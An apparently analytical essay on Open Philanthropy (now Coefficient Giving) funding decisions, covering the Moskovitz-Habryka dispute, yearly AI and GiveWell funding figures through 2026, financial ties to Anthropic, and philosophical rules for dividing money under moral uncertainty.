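Habryka had a direct stake in this because his non-profit, Lightcone Infrastructure, had previously taken Open Philanthropy's money and no longer qualified for it. Lightcone runs LessWrong and a conference campus, and he considered this AI safety work because thousands of people in the field used what it built.

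### Moskovitz and Habryka in the comments

Good Ventures had cited its leaders' limited time and energy. Habryka suspected this was a polite way of saying that the couple did not value the work and Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He guessed that they also disliked anything that might hurt their reputations or seem weird. Moskovitz at first called this second guess basically right. He later took this back because readers had reduced everything he said to public relations.

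Moskovitz wrote that he was short of energy, attention and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". He said he spent some energy on nearly every cause, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. He had thought for a long time about insect welfare and was still not convinced that it should get money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of small areas like this kept growing. He had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

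Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and did not want to find that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. Some readers suggested that he endow an independent organisation to make the stranger grants. He had once proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would blame him anyway. In 2019, for example, he funded a group for unrelated work. The group later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, and many people in San Francisco reviled Moskovitz for supporting Boudin, although he had not voted for him.

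Moskovitz's complaint about rationalists was about decoupling, their term for judging an idea apart from the person who holds it and that person's other beliefs. He thought this had become a purity test, and that it brought in people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. He had tried to exclude grants one at a time, but his first impressions were a poor guide to which ones he would regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. So he excluded whole categories. He knew this would lose some value, and wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

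Habryka wanted a different test, saying, "I just want to be evaluated on my impact on actual AI risk." He said Good Ventures had blacklisted certain associations and conclusions rather than simply reducing its number of priorities, so a group doing excellent work on AI could lose its funding over something else it did. Moskovitz acknowledged that this was broadly correct and said he could not get to know every grantee. Habryka found this explanation reasonable, though he thought the announcement should have made it clearer.

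They also disagreed about what attracts other donors. Habryka believed that the odd topics and the freedom to follow an argument anywhere had drawn in Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, three technology entrepreneurs who fund AI safety. Moskovitz thought that the movement had been losing its appeal to other funders and that a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question. Another reader pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press was about FTX and AI risk, yet Good Ventures was still funding AI risk work. This fits Moskovitz's claim that reputation was only part of the reason for the cuts, since a donor who cared chiefly about headlines would have cut something else.

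Moskovitz advised rationalists who wanted full discretion to find funders who sincerely shared their outlook. His right to decide how to spend his own money is hard to dispute, but the advice was less helpful in practice because no other funder of AI safety was nearly as large. Habryka said that he had spent years trying to fix this through two grant programmes, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and discouraged him from working on them. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it. He had hoped that FTX was the first of many new funders, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost.

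### Safe, and obviously safe

Habryka made his fullest public case in April 2025, on a podcast that Van Nostrand hosts with Timothy Telleen-Lawton. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand 2025) summarises Habryka's claim that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a good grant had to be obviously unlikely to cause embarrassment, not just unlikely to, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

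The mechanism is plausible. A grant might look strange at first but win Moskovitz's approval after an hour's explanation. If staff can't get that hour with him, they have to guess whether he would approve, and a wrong guess loses them some of his trust. They therefore have reason to recommend only grants that need no explaining, so his caution blocks more good grants than he would have turned down himself. Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS, so it is easy to believe that there aren't enough hours to explain every such grant.

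But Van Nostrand acknowledged that this is one side's account. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode and sent a written response. In the LessWrong comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener objected that the emphasis on reputation left out Moskovitz's sense of moral responsibility and made him look worse than he deserved. Habryka did not want the donor to take all the blame. He thought Open Philanthropy had made grievous mistakes of its own and had done net harm even apart from Good Ventures, although he was much less confident of this. He guessed it would probably have been good for the world if Karnofsky had stayed in charge.

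In an earlier LessWrong comment, which he labelled partly speculative, Habryka wrote that perhaps none of the organisations he had historically been excited about could still get Open Philanthropy's money. He named MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, his own Lightcone and many others. He corrected part of this himself, saying that the Alignment Research Center and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had mostly been avoiding the money themselves because of conflicts of interest. He also remembered that two groups he liked, FAR AI and AI Impacts, had received grants fairly recently.

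Another commenter didn't mind Open Philanthropy keeping its distance from parts of the rationalist world but was more troubled by its influence on policy. This critic said that it had tried to restrain people who wanted to tell policymakers plainly that AI might escape human control. The critic also said that it had steered too much talent into testing models and designing companies' voluntary safety policies, because it trusted the companies too much. The critic conceded that it was hard to find people who both understood the danger and had policy experience. If the critic is right, these were errors of staff judgement, and a braver donor would not have corrected them.

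### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, answered some of this criticism in late 2024. He wrote that his colleagues turned down most of the projects they saw, for many reasons, and that most guesses he had heard about those reasons were wrong. Often they thought a project was good but that someone else should fund it. A European policy group, for example, may be better off with local funders, and some groups prefer money from a source without Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. His colleagues also advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from these donors, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding.

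He also denied that the funder was soft on AI companies. He thought the leading companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions and needed substantial regulation. Several grantees regularly criticised the companies, and he wished more would. Most of the AI money had gone to training people and basic research, because he and his colleagues were unsure which dangers mattered most and how to reduce them.

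Muehlhauser first wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre policy projects "to several funders". A reader noticed that he had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them, and Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of this work. He said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. He also said that good projects were scarcer than money, with millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them.

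Habryka was not reassured. He estimated that about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, so other donors could not cover what Good Ventures refused to fund. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, and Habryka acknowledged that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance. They could both be right, because other donors can matter a great deal in one small field while adding very little to the total. Muehlhauser showed that a refusal by Good Ventures did not always end a project, but he did not show that a group like Lightcone could replace the money.

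The October 2025 update made a larger concession by reopening part of the list. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change in practice, because it now worked so much with other donors, and it asked to hear about promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. Critics had been right that the limits were excluding work that staff wanted to fund, but the limits proved less permanent than the harshest critics had feared.

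### Many causes or one donor

Moskovitz and Habryka were arguing about particular grants and communities, so any lesson for worldview diversification is an inference from what they wrote.

Moskovitz's account gives some support to the idea that a funder with many causes becomes more cautious in each. Every cause took some of his attention, so each new one added to his burden. In 2016, Karnofsky had recognized that an extra cause would require specialists and take up their colleagues' time, but he had not counted the time of the donor, who has to answer for every cause. Trouble in one cause can also spread to others. A donor who funded only AI safety would probably never have made the grant that linked Moskovitz to Boudin.

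However, most of what the rationalists lost would have been at risk under an AI-only funder too. Moskovitz worried that the topic of digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious robots, as in the *Terminator* films, and a donor who funded only AI safety would have more reason to worry about that. His objections to decoupling were unrelated to malaria or hen welfare. Good Ventures also relaxed its limits in 2025 without giving up any of its main causes.

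By Habryka's account, Tallinn picks people with very different views and gives them wide latitude, and his money has gone to AI safety, longevity research and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. Funding such varied work has not made him cautious, though he gives on a smaller scale than Open Philanthropy. This suggests that a donor's caution depends more on his temperament and his trust in his advisers than on how many causes he funds.

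Worldview diversification protects a funder against backing the wrong set of beliefs, but not against a change in what the donor will tolerate, because every bucket draws on the same fortune. Berger came close to saying this in 2024, when he called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. He proposed bringing in more donors to reduce that risk.

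### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Habryka launched a platform meant to bring in more donors and give them a wider choice of advisers. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due around 23 October and further rounds every three months.

Each funder ranks the projects they want to support, or the evaluators they trust to choose for them. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has a budget of $10 million and the other $5 million, and both want a project to get $90,000, the first pays $60,000 and the second $30,000. If only one of them wants it, that funder can pay for it alone, and nobody can veto the grant. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. The first evaluators included Yudkowsky, Van Nostrand and Habryka himself.

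Another of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he expected a wave of new donors who had grown rich from AI companies. He thought that by default they would give to safe, easily explained projects or to cautious intermediaries, and would miss small, strange projects. Habryka had made much the same complaint about Open Philanthropy.

Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. If the round went well, Moskovitz would give $10 million over the first year, around 1% of what Coefficient Giving directed in a year. Funders on the platform can restrict their own money however they like, so Moskovitz could help fund the projects he believed in and leave the rest to people who wanted to take responsibility for them.

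## What the funder gave to AI and to other causes, 2015 to 2026

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, probably more than it had given the field in all previous years combined. It has also promised $1 billion for 2026 to the health programmes that GiveWell recommends, nearly doubling what it had promised them over the previous decade. AI has received the kind of money its advocates wanted without any cut to funding for malaria nets.

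### The record by year

The AI and biosecurity figures from 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the row for the early years relies mostly on an outside tally. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | All causes | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 alone | – | At least $34 million | – | $75 million |
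| 2017 to about 2023 | About $2.8 billion | About $336 million | – | About $700 million |
| 2024 | About $650 million | $168 million | $30 million | About $100 million |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | $65 million | About $100 million |
| 2026 | $2 billion or more expected | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September | $1 billion promised |
| 2027–2028 | – | – | – | $3.5 billion promised |

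Some of the table's entries are estimates. Coefficient Giving reported that its 2025 total was more than 50% above the previous year's, which puts 2024 at around $650 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), it promised $300 million over three years to GiveWell's recommendations in October 2023, and the table divides this evenly across the three years. By December 2025 its total promised to those recommendations had passed $1 billion, so about $700 million must have come before the 2023 pledge.

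In the early years, GiveWell's programmes got about twice as much as AI safety. AI overtook them in 2024 and got more than three times as much in 2025. In 2026 the two are roughly level. But GiveWell's programmes are only part of the global health work, which also includes vaccine research and a fund to reduce lead poisoning.

### Before 2024

Open Philanthropy's AI giving started small. By Hoffman's count, its AI safety grants up to April 2017 came to less than $30 million, excluding its grant to OpenAI. The OpenAI and MIRI grants brought its AI giving for 2017 to at least $34 million, less than half of what GiveWell's top charities got that year.

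The best available figure for the years after that is second-hand. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites a LessWrong analysis that counted about $336 million for AI safety since 2017, or 12% of $2.8 billion in total giving. Longterm Wiki gives the period as 2017 to 2024, but the tally probably stopped earlier. If it included the $168 million that the organisation reports for 2024, only $168 million would be left for the previous seven years, an average of $24 million a year, which is less than Open Philanthropy committed in 2017 alone.

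The overall total also suggests that the $2.8 billion count stops before the end of 2024. Smith wrote that the organisation had given $7 billion in all by September 2026, and Berger told him that it had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025. Subtracting at least $2 billion for 2026, $1 billion for 2025 and $650 million for 2024 leaves no more than about $3.3 billion up to the end of 2023. The count therefore fits some point in 2023 much better than the end of 2024. If it does stop in 2023, AI safety had received about $855 million by the end of 2025 (336 + 168 + 351).

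Biosecurity has a smaller record. According to Longterm Wiki, the fund's own page lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. The fund gave only $95 million of this in 2024 and 2025, so most of the money went out either before 2024 or during the 2026 expansion.

The FTX collapse in November 2022 interrupted the growth of all this work. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments and then raised its standard for funding just as more groups needed its help.

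Open Philanthropy also raised its standard for global health grants in 2023, partly because Good Ventures' assets had fallen, so AI was not singled out. By the end of 2022, longtermist work had received about 30% of allocated funding, compared with the 12% in the tally for AI safety. Longtermist work also covered pandemics and other subjects, and the tally may have used a narrow definition of AI safety.

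### What counts as AI money

Published figures for the funder's AI giving in 2025 range from $157 million to about $400 million, largely because they cover different things.

The lowest figure covers only technical AI safety research. Funding for this research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The $351 million also includes security and field-building, such as training people and setting up organisations. Funding for those two categories together rose from $122 million to $194 million. Technical research therefore accounted for about 60% of the overall increase, though it received just over a quarter of the total in 2024.

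An outside tally of public grants from two of the organisation's funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general, came to $400 million. The second fund may include grants that have little to do with AI, which would make the tally too high, but the tally also leaves out any grants that were never made public. There are probably some, because the tally includes 226 grants and the technical team alone reported making more than 200. The organisation's own figure of $351 million may leave out AI policy work, which its description of the figure does not mention. The two totals differ by only about 14%, and by either one, AI giving roughly doubled in a year.

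The 2026 figure is harder to interpret because it counts commitments, and some of the largest will be spent over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will get $68 million over three. The organisation's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new research group led by Geoffrey Irving. A few grants this large can change a year's total a great deal. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

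Nobody at Coefficient Giving seems to have planned this in March, when Berger warned in his letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because some of his teams would focus on creating organisations that could use more money later.

### Two fifths of the money in 2025

AI and biosecurity together received $416 million in 2025. That is 41.6% of $1 billion, which is the source of the rough 40% figure. AI alone received 35%. By the same calculation, the combined share was about 30% in 2024, so it rose by roughly ten percentage points in a year.

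The organisation reported its 2025 total only as "over $1 billion". If the total was $1.1 billion, the combined share falls to 38%. Using the outside tally of $400 million for AI raises the share to between 42% and 47%. The share also depends on timing, because a grant can count in full in the year it is approved even if the grantee receives the money over several years. Redwood got a $36 million grant in November 2025, about a tenth of the year's AI figure. Approving it two months later would have lowered the combined share for 2025 by about two points.

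Even allowing for these uncertainties, AI was not a minor cause by 2025, and 40% is well short of the near-total commitment that proponents of the dilution objection want.

### From $175 million to $4.5 billion for GiveWell

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It expected this to be a little over 10% of its total giving in 2026, which implies that it planned to give somewhat less than $1.75 billion.

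It settled on that sum mainly by comparing the weakest grants each organisation would make. Staff at the two organisations had scored samples of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's methods rated GiveWell's grants about 11% higher than GiveWell's own methods did, but rated Coefficient Giving's own grants about three times as high as GiveWell's researchers did. GiveWell was more sceptical of assumptions about how often policy campaigns succeed and how long the benefits last.

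Coefficient Giving gave the two sets of researchers equal weight and raised its adjustment in GiveWell's favour from 1.18 to 1.6. It had also learned that 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants came from better health rather than higher incomes, not the 50% it had assumed. Because it values health 25% more highly relative to income than GiveWell does, this raised its estimate of the grants' value by another 6%. Together, the two changes (1.6/1.18 × 1.06) made GiveWell's grants look 44% better than before. The grants had not changed, but the revision to how it compared the two sets of estimates made a strong case for giving GiveWell more.

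The increase to $1 billion came in July 2026. Coefficient Giving called it "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and said it expected much more money for such programmes in future, from Good Ventures and others. It wanted to save lives while doing so was still relatively cheap, and to help charities grow before the new money arrived. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), published in September, again described the increase as a one-off surge.

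By the end of November the surge had become much larger. Reid announced new promises of $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. If the malaria money is split evenly between the years, GiveWell's programmes will get $2.5 billion in 2027, two and a half times the amount that had seemed exceptional in July. The increase may still prove temporary, since the only money promised for 2028 is for malaria, but a charity that had prepared for a drop in 2027 would have been mistaken about the timing.

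By 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, worth $373.4 million. That left more than $600 million still to allocate of the $1 billion it had committed for the year. In December 2025, it had warned that GiveWell probably could not spend even the original $175 million within the year. The $1 billion was more than twice the $418 million that GiveWell granted from all donors in 2025, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

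Some of the 2027 and 2028 money will therefore go through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, with which GiveWell is starting its malaria expansion. The money will be reserved for malaria programmes that meet GiveWell's standard of cost-effectiveness. GiveWell will make these grants itself, whereas Coefficient Giving used to fund each recommended grant directly.

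The organisation's largest grant ever is for malaria nets. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it would provide $212 million of a $276 million grant for the Against Malaria Foundation's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with GiveWell paying the rest. That is a third more than the organisation's largest AI grant, which went to Resolution.

Coefficient Giving believes, based on GiveWell's estimates, that the first $1 billion or so of the money that critics wanted for AI saved over 100,000 lives. That is around $10,000 per life, about twice GiveWell's usual figure for its top charities, but some of the grants aim to raise incomes or prevent illness, and some had not yet had their full effect.

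### Compared with the 2018 forecasts

Karnofsky forecast that longtermist work would get at least half of the funder's capital, so yearly grants can test the forecast only loosely. The share going to AI and biosecurity, used here as a proxy for longtermist work, was still about 30% in 2024 and about 40% in 2025.

Whether AI and biosecurity get more than half of the funder's 2026 giving depends on how much of its $1 billion promise to GiveWell is counted. This estimate assumes that they get $1.15 billion between them and that everything else, apart from GiveWell's recommendations, gets roughly $480 million, as it did in 2025. If the full promise counts, the year's total is about $2.6 billion and the share for AI and biosecurity is 44%. If only the $373 million already granted counts, the total is $2 billion and the share is 57%. The second total matches Smith's report in September that the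 organisation was on track to give away $2 billion. This suggests that his figure did not include the whole promise, though the match may be partly luck, since other causes are also growing.

The forecast will probably look worse in 2027. If GiveWell's programmes get $2.5 billion and the other causes stay near $500 million, AI and biosecurity would need $3 billion to make up half of the total.

Karnofsky's minimum of 10% for straightforward charity has held up better. GiveWell's recommendations received about 10% of giving in 2025, and the amount promised to them for 2026 is almost 40% of a larger total. The organisation increased this funding mainly because it expected to have much more money in future.

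He forecast that farm animals would get a substantial allocation, no smaller than the existing one. Coefficient Giving gave dollar amounts when it announced its AI and biosecurity increases, but for farm animals it said only that giving was growing significantly in 2026. The animal programme's 2025 funding came out of the remaining $480 million, which also covered scientific research, housing, economic growth and most of the global health work. Berger has reported the programme's results but not its spending. He credits it with improving the lives of over 3 billion animals, and projects another 10 billion over the next ten years if the reforms it has helped win stay in place.

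### Where the new money comes from

Most of the growth so far has come from Tuna and Moskovitz. Good Ventures' available assets rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, and the couple want to give faster. Total giving grew by more than that in 2025 alone, so they were probably giving away a larger share of their fortune than before.

Other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024, which accounts for roughly $100 million of the year's $350 million increase. Good Ventures' share of the total fell from about 85% to about 80%. On these figures, Habryka was right in his argument with Muehlhauser that one donor still dominated, but his estimate of 95% was too high for the organisation as a whole. Much of the outside money goes to causes other than AI. Coefficient Giving told Transformer, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions.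 Where will it go?*, that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years.

The largest possible source of funding is wealth from AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Berger told Smith that if donors from Anthropic and OpenAI gave away 10% of their expected philanthropic assets each year, they would give around $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He had "basically no idea" how much of this would reach his organisation.

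Very little of this money can have arrived yet, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value moves with the share price. Transformer had estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

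Coefficient Giving is in effect spending Good Ventures' money early because it expects money from these other fortunes later. It describes the future money for global health as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of very volatile assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health. If each turned out to be half of what the staff expect, the total would be an eighth of what they expect. They think the total is as likely to be far more than they expect as to be low or zero.

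The low outcome has a precedent. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its stake later sold for $884 million, but the proceeds went to repaying FTX's customers, as Fortune (2025) reported. The grantees who had counted on FTX's Future Fund got none of the money.

This weakens worldview diversification in a way that Karnofsky did not consider in his 2016 essay, because the organisation's plans for malaria nets now depend partly on the share prices of AI companies. A crash in those shares would leave less money for both nets and AI grants. If the shares crashed because AI had stopped improving, the AI grants might be less urgent, but children would still need the nets just as much.

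### Financial ties to AI companies

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. The New York Times reported on the day of Anthropic's listing that his stake was expected to be worth billions. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduced part of the Times article, in which Moskovitz said he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. He has also written on social media that Anthropic and the rest of the industry are moving too fast for society to control.

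Karnofsky joined Anthropic after leaving Open Philanthropy and led the latest revision of the company's safety policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The 2017 grant to OpenAI was a donation and gave the funder no shares.

Some critics believe these connections affect the grants. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Neither statement is evidence of how staff decided on any grant. The ties are public, and some of the reporting on them comes from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

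Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies that do AI safety or biosecurity work, since some of the most important work happens in businesses. In October 2026 it promised to give any shares it receives this way to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), it will donate the shares immediately, so that by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies it funds. This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy credibly independent. The shares will not produce cash for some time, and nobody knows how much they will be worth.

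The pledge applies to the organisation's investments from then on and does not mention the couple's much older stake in Anthropic. But the reason for the pledge applies to that stake too. If a small holding in a start-up could make people doubt the organisation's advice on AI policy, a holding worth billions in a leading AI company gives them more reason to. Even if Tuna and Moskovitz give away every dollar, a higher Anthropic share price means more money for the causes they care about, while some of the groups they fund are asking governments to restrain the company.

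## Whether worldviews can be compared on one scale

A donor who can measure help for hens, malaria patients and future generations in a single unit should spend each dollar wherever it buys the most of that unit. The only reason to spread the money would be diminishing returns. Without a common unit, the donor needs some other rule for dividing the money. Open Philanthropy doubted that a common unit exists, while people who want nearly all the money to go to AI risk usually assume that one does.

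### Human lives or hen lives

In 2018, Open Philanthropy pointed out that a donor who is unsure whether hens matter can use probabilities in two reasonable ways, which give opposite results. In its example, $500 improves either one year of human life or 500,000 years of hen life. Suppose that a hen counts 1% as much as a human on one moral view, and not at all on the other.

If the donor measures value in human lives and thinks there is a 10% chance that hens matter, a hen is worth 0.1% of a human on average. That makes 500,000 hen-years worth 500 human-years, so even at those odds the hen campaigns do 500 times as much good as the health charities.

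Now suppose the donor measures value in hen lives. If hens matter, a human is worth 100 hens. If only humans matter, a human is worth far more, say a billion hens. With a 10% chance that only humans matter, a human is worth about 100 million hens on average, and the health charities do 200 times as much good as the campaigns.

The two methods give opposite rankings even when the donor's beliefs are the same. For a donor who thinks the two views equally likely, the campaigns come out ahead by 2,500 to 1 when value is measured in human lives, and the charities come out ahead by 1,000 to 1 when it is measured in hen lives.

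This happens because each method holds a different value fixed. Counting in human lives assumes that a human matters equally whichever view is right, so far more is at stake if hens matter too. Counting in hen lives holds a hen's value fixed instead, so far more is at stake if a human is worth a billion hens. The view with more at stake dominates the average, and the choice of unit determines which view that is. Philosophers call this the two envelopes problem.

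Karnofsky found it more intuitive to count in human lives, because someone who thinks animals matter sees more total value at stake in the world. But he knew of no clear principle for choosing a unit. He was also unsure how far the problem extended, which was one reason he planned to compromise on the sizes of the buckets.

He thought the same analysis applied to future generations. If a donor measures value in present lives, a small chance that future people matter makes the far future overwhelmingly important. But if the donor measures value in future lives, a small chance that future people barely matter makes each person alive today worth a vast number of them, which favours malaria nets.

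The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord think the right unit is obvious in some of these cases. For example, two utilitarians might agree about human welfare and differ only over whether animals count. Since they agree on how to treat humans, saving a human life should matter equally on both views. Lloyd replies in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that they don't agree on how to treat humans, because only one of them would ever harm a human to benefit animals. One could just as well argue that human welfare matters more on the view where nothing else matters.

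Lloyd's stronger case compares utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness with those who want the highest average. Suppose the world's population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. The total rises by as much happiness as 6 billion people had before, and the average falls by half of what the average person had. If a unit of total happiness and a unit of average happiness are equally important, the change matters 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. Lloyd finds this implausible and argues that no other exchange rate works in every case. He concludes that comparing the size of values across moral theories is impossible.

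The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because some pairs of theories may have no sensible exchange rate while others do. Incommensurability may justify not moving money from hens to malaria, or from malaria to longtermist causes. But it doesn't answer the argument for AI grants that counts only people alive today, because that argument measures malaria nets and AI grants alike in lives saved.

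### What a donor should do when torn

Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting under moral uncertainty, with sharply different implications for a donor like Open Philanthropy. Lloyd tests them on someone who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. In his example the money for future generations goes to fighting climate change, but work on AI risk can take its place. On each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in the favoured cause as in the other, and returns do not diminish.

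The most popular rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an action. The donor scores each option on every theory, weights the scores by credence and picks the option with the highest average. A dollar for nets scores 3.4 (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) and a dollar for AI risk scores 2.6, so the donor gives everything to nets. If AI work were more than seven times as good as nets on the future-minded theory, rather than five times, the donor would give everything to AI risk.

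The rule needs a common unit, and it can let a theory the donor hardly believes determine the whole decision, a problem known as fanaticism. If AI work is 1,000 times as good as nets on the future-minded theory, then under the rule a donor with only 1% credence in that theory should still give every dollar to AI. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a woman, Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But there are about 10^19 insects, over a billion for every human, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering.

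Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether Heiyau is making a mistake. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule which avoids fanaticism is objectionably timid, because at some point it forbids accepting a tiny loss of probability for any gain, however large. People who want to concentrate on AI risk can reasonably answer that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, but only if they think both that AI catastrophe is fairly likely and that grants have a fair chance of preventing it.

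One way to limit fanaticism is to rescale the theories before averaging them, so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely they differ across the options. If the donor is choosing only between nets and AI risk, the choice then depends only on the donor's credences, because an advantage of 1,000 to 1 for AI becomes the same size as an advantage of 5 to 1 for nets. The donor with 60% credence in global health gives everything to nets.

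The best-known difficulty is that the scale depends on which options the donor includes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grantmaker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether to count animals and has applications for cash transfers, vegan leaflets and eradicating a disease that mostly harms people. A fourth applicant wants to search for a migraine treatment by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. Leaflets are far better than the rat experiments if animals count and just as good if they don't, so the fourth application should make no difference.

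With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's scores and equal credence in the two theories, the disease programme wins among the first three applications, but cash transfers win narrowly once the rat experiments are added. The experiments are so bad if animals count that they widen the spread of that theory's scores, and rescaling then shrinks the differences between its other scores. To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across options that no other option matches or beats on every theory.

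Their own proposal is to imagine a negotiator for each theory and apply the mathematician John Nash's solution for bargaining between people. For each option, the donor works out how much each negotiator gains compared with what would happen if the talks failed, raises that gain to the power of the donor's credence in the theory, and multiplies the results. The donor then chooses the option with the largest product. Suppose each negotiator expects that if the talks fail, all the money will go to the other cause, which is the worst result on their own theory. Each one's gain is then proportional to the share that their favoured cause gets. Giving a share h to nets yields a product proportional to h^0.6 × (1 − h)^0.4, which is largest when h is 0.6, so nets get 60% and AI risk gets 40%. Making AI work 1,000 times as valuable multiplies every product by the same number, so the shares stay the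 same.

Bargaining between worldviews needs no common unit, but nobody can say what would happen if this hypothetical bargaining failed, and the result can depend heavily on what the donor assumes. If failure left both causes unfunded, for example, nets would get 65%, but only about 50% once AI work was 1,000 times as valuable. Under some assumptions, a theory with only 1% credence can determine the outcome. The rule also treats a 60/40 split as no better than tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. They tentatively prefer at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

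The result of bargaining also depends on whether the donor settles decisions separately or together. In another of their examples, Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk, and whether to kill one person or let two die. The money matters far more than the killing under utilitarianism, and far less under common-sense morality. If Jenny bargains over the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she funds work on extinction risk and kills nobody, which is nearly ideal on both theories. A foundation that settles each budget in isolation could miss similar compromises.

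Lloyd treats the imaginary negotiators as property owners. Each owns a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in their theory and can spend it, trade it or make contracts. In the example, neither gains from trading, so nets again get 60% and AI risk 40%. Lloyd considers this fairer than Nash's solution, under which a negotiator who dislikes risk can end up with a smaller share. In one version of his example, Nash's solution gives the global health theory only half the money, even though the donor has 60% credence in it.

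The right to make contracts matters because owners who act alone can waste all their money. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she splits her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Malaria nets are better than that result on both theories, so the owners would agree to buy nets instead.

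The main objection to Lloyd's theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. If the donor came to believe that a hundred times as much depended on her choice under the future-minded theory, her allocation would stay the same. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks stakes can't be meaningfully compared across theories. His rule looks badly insensitive to stakes to anyone who thinks they can.

The table shows how the donor would divide the money on each rule, using the assumptions above and varying two numbers.

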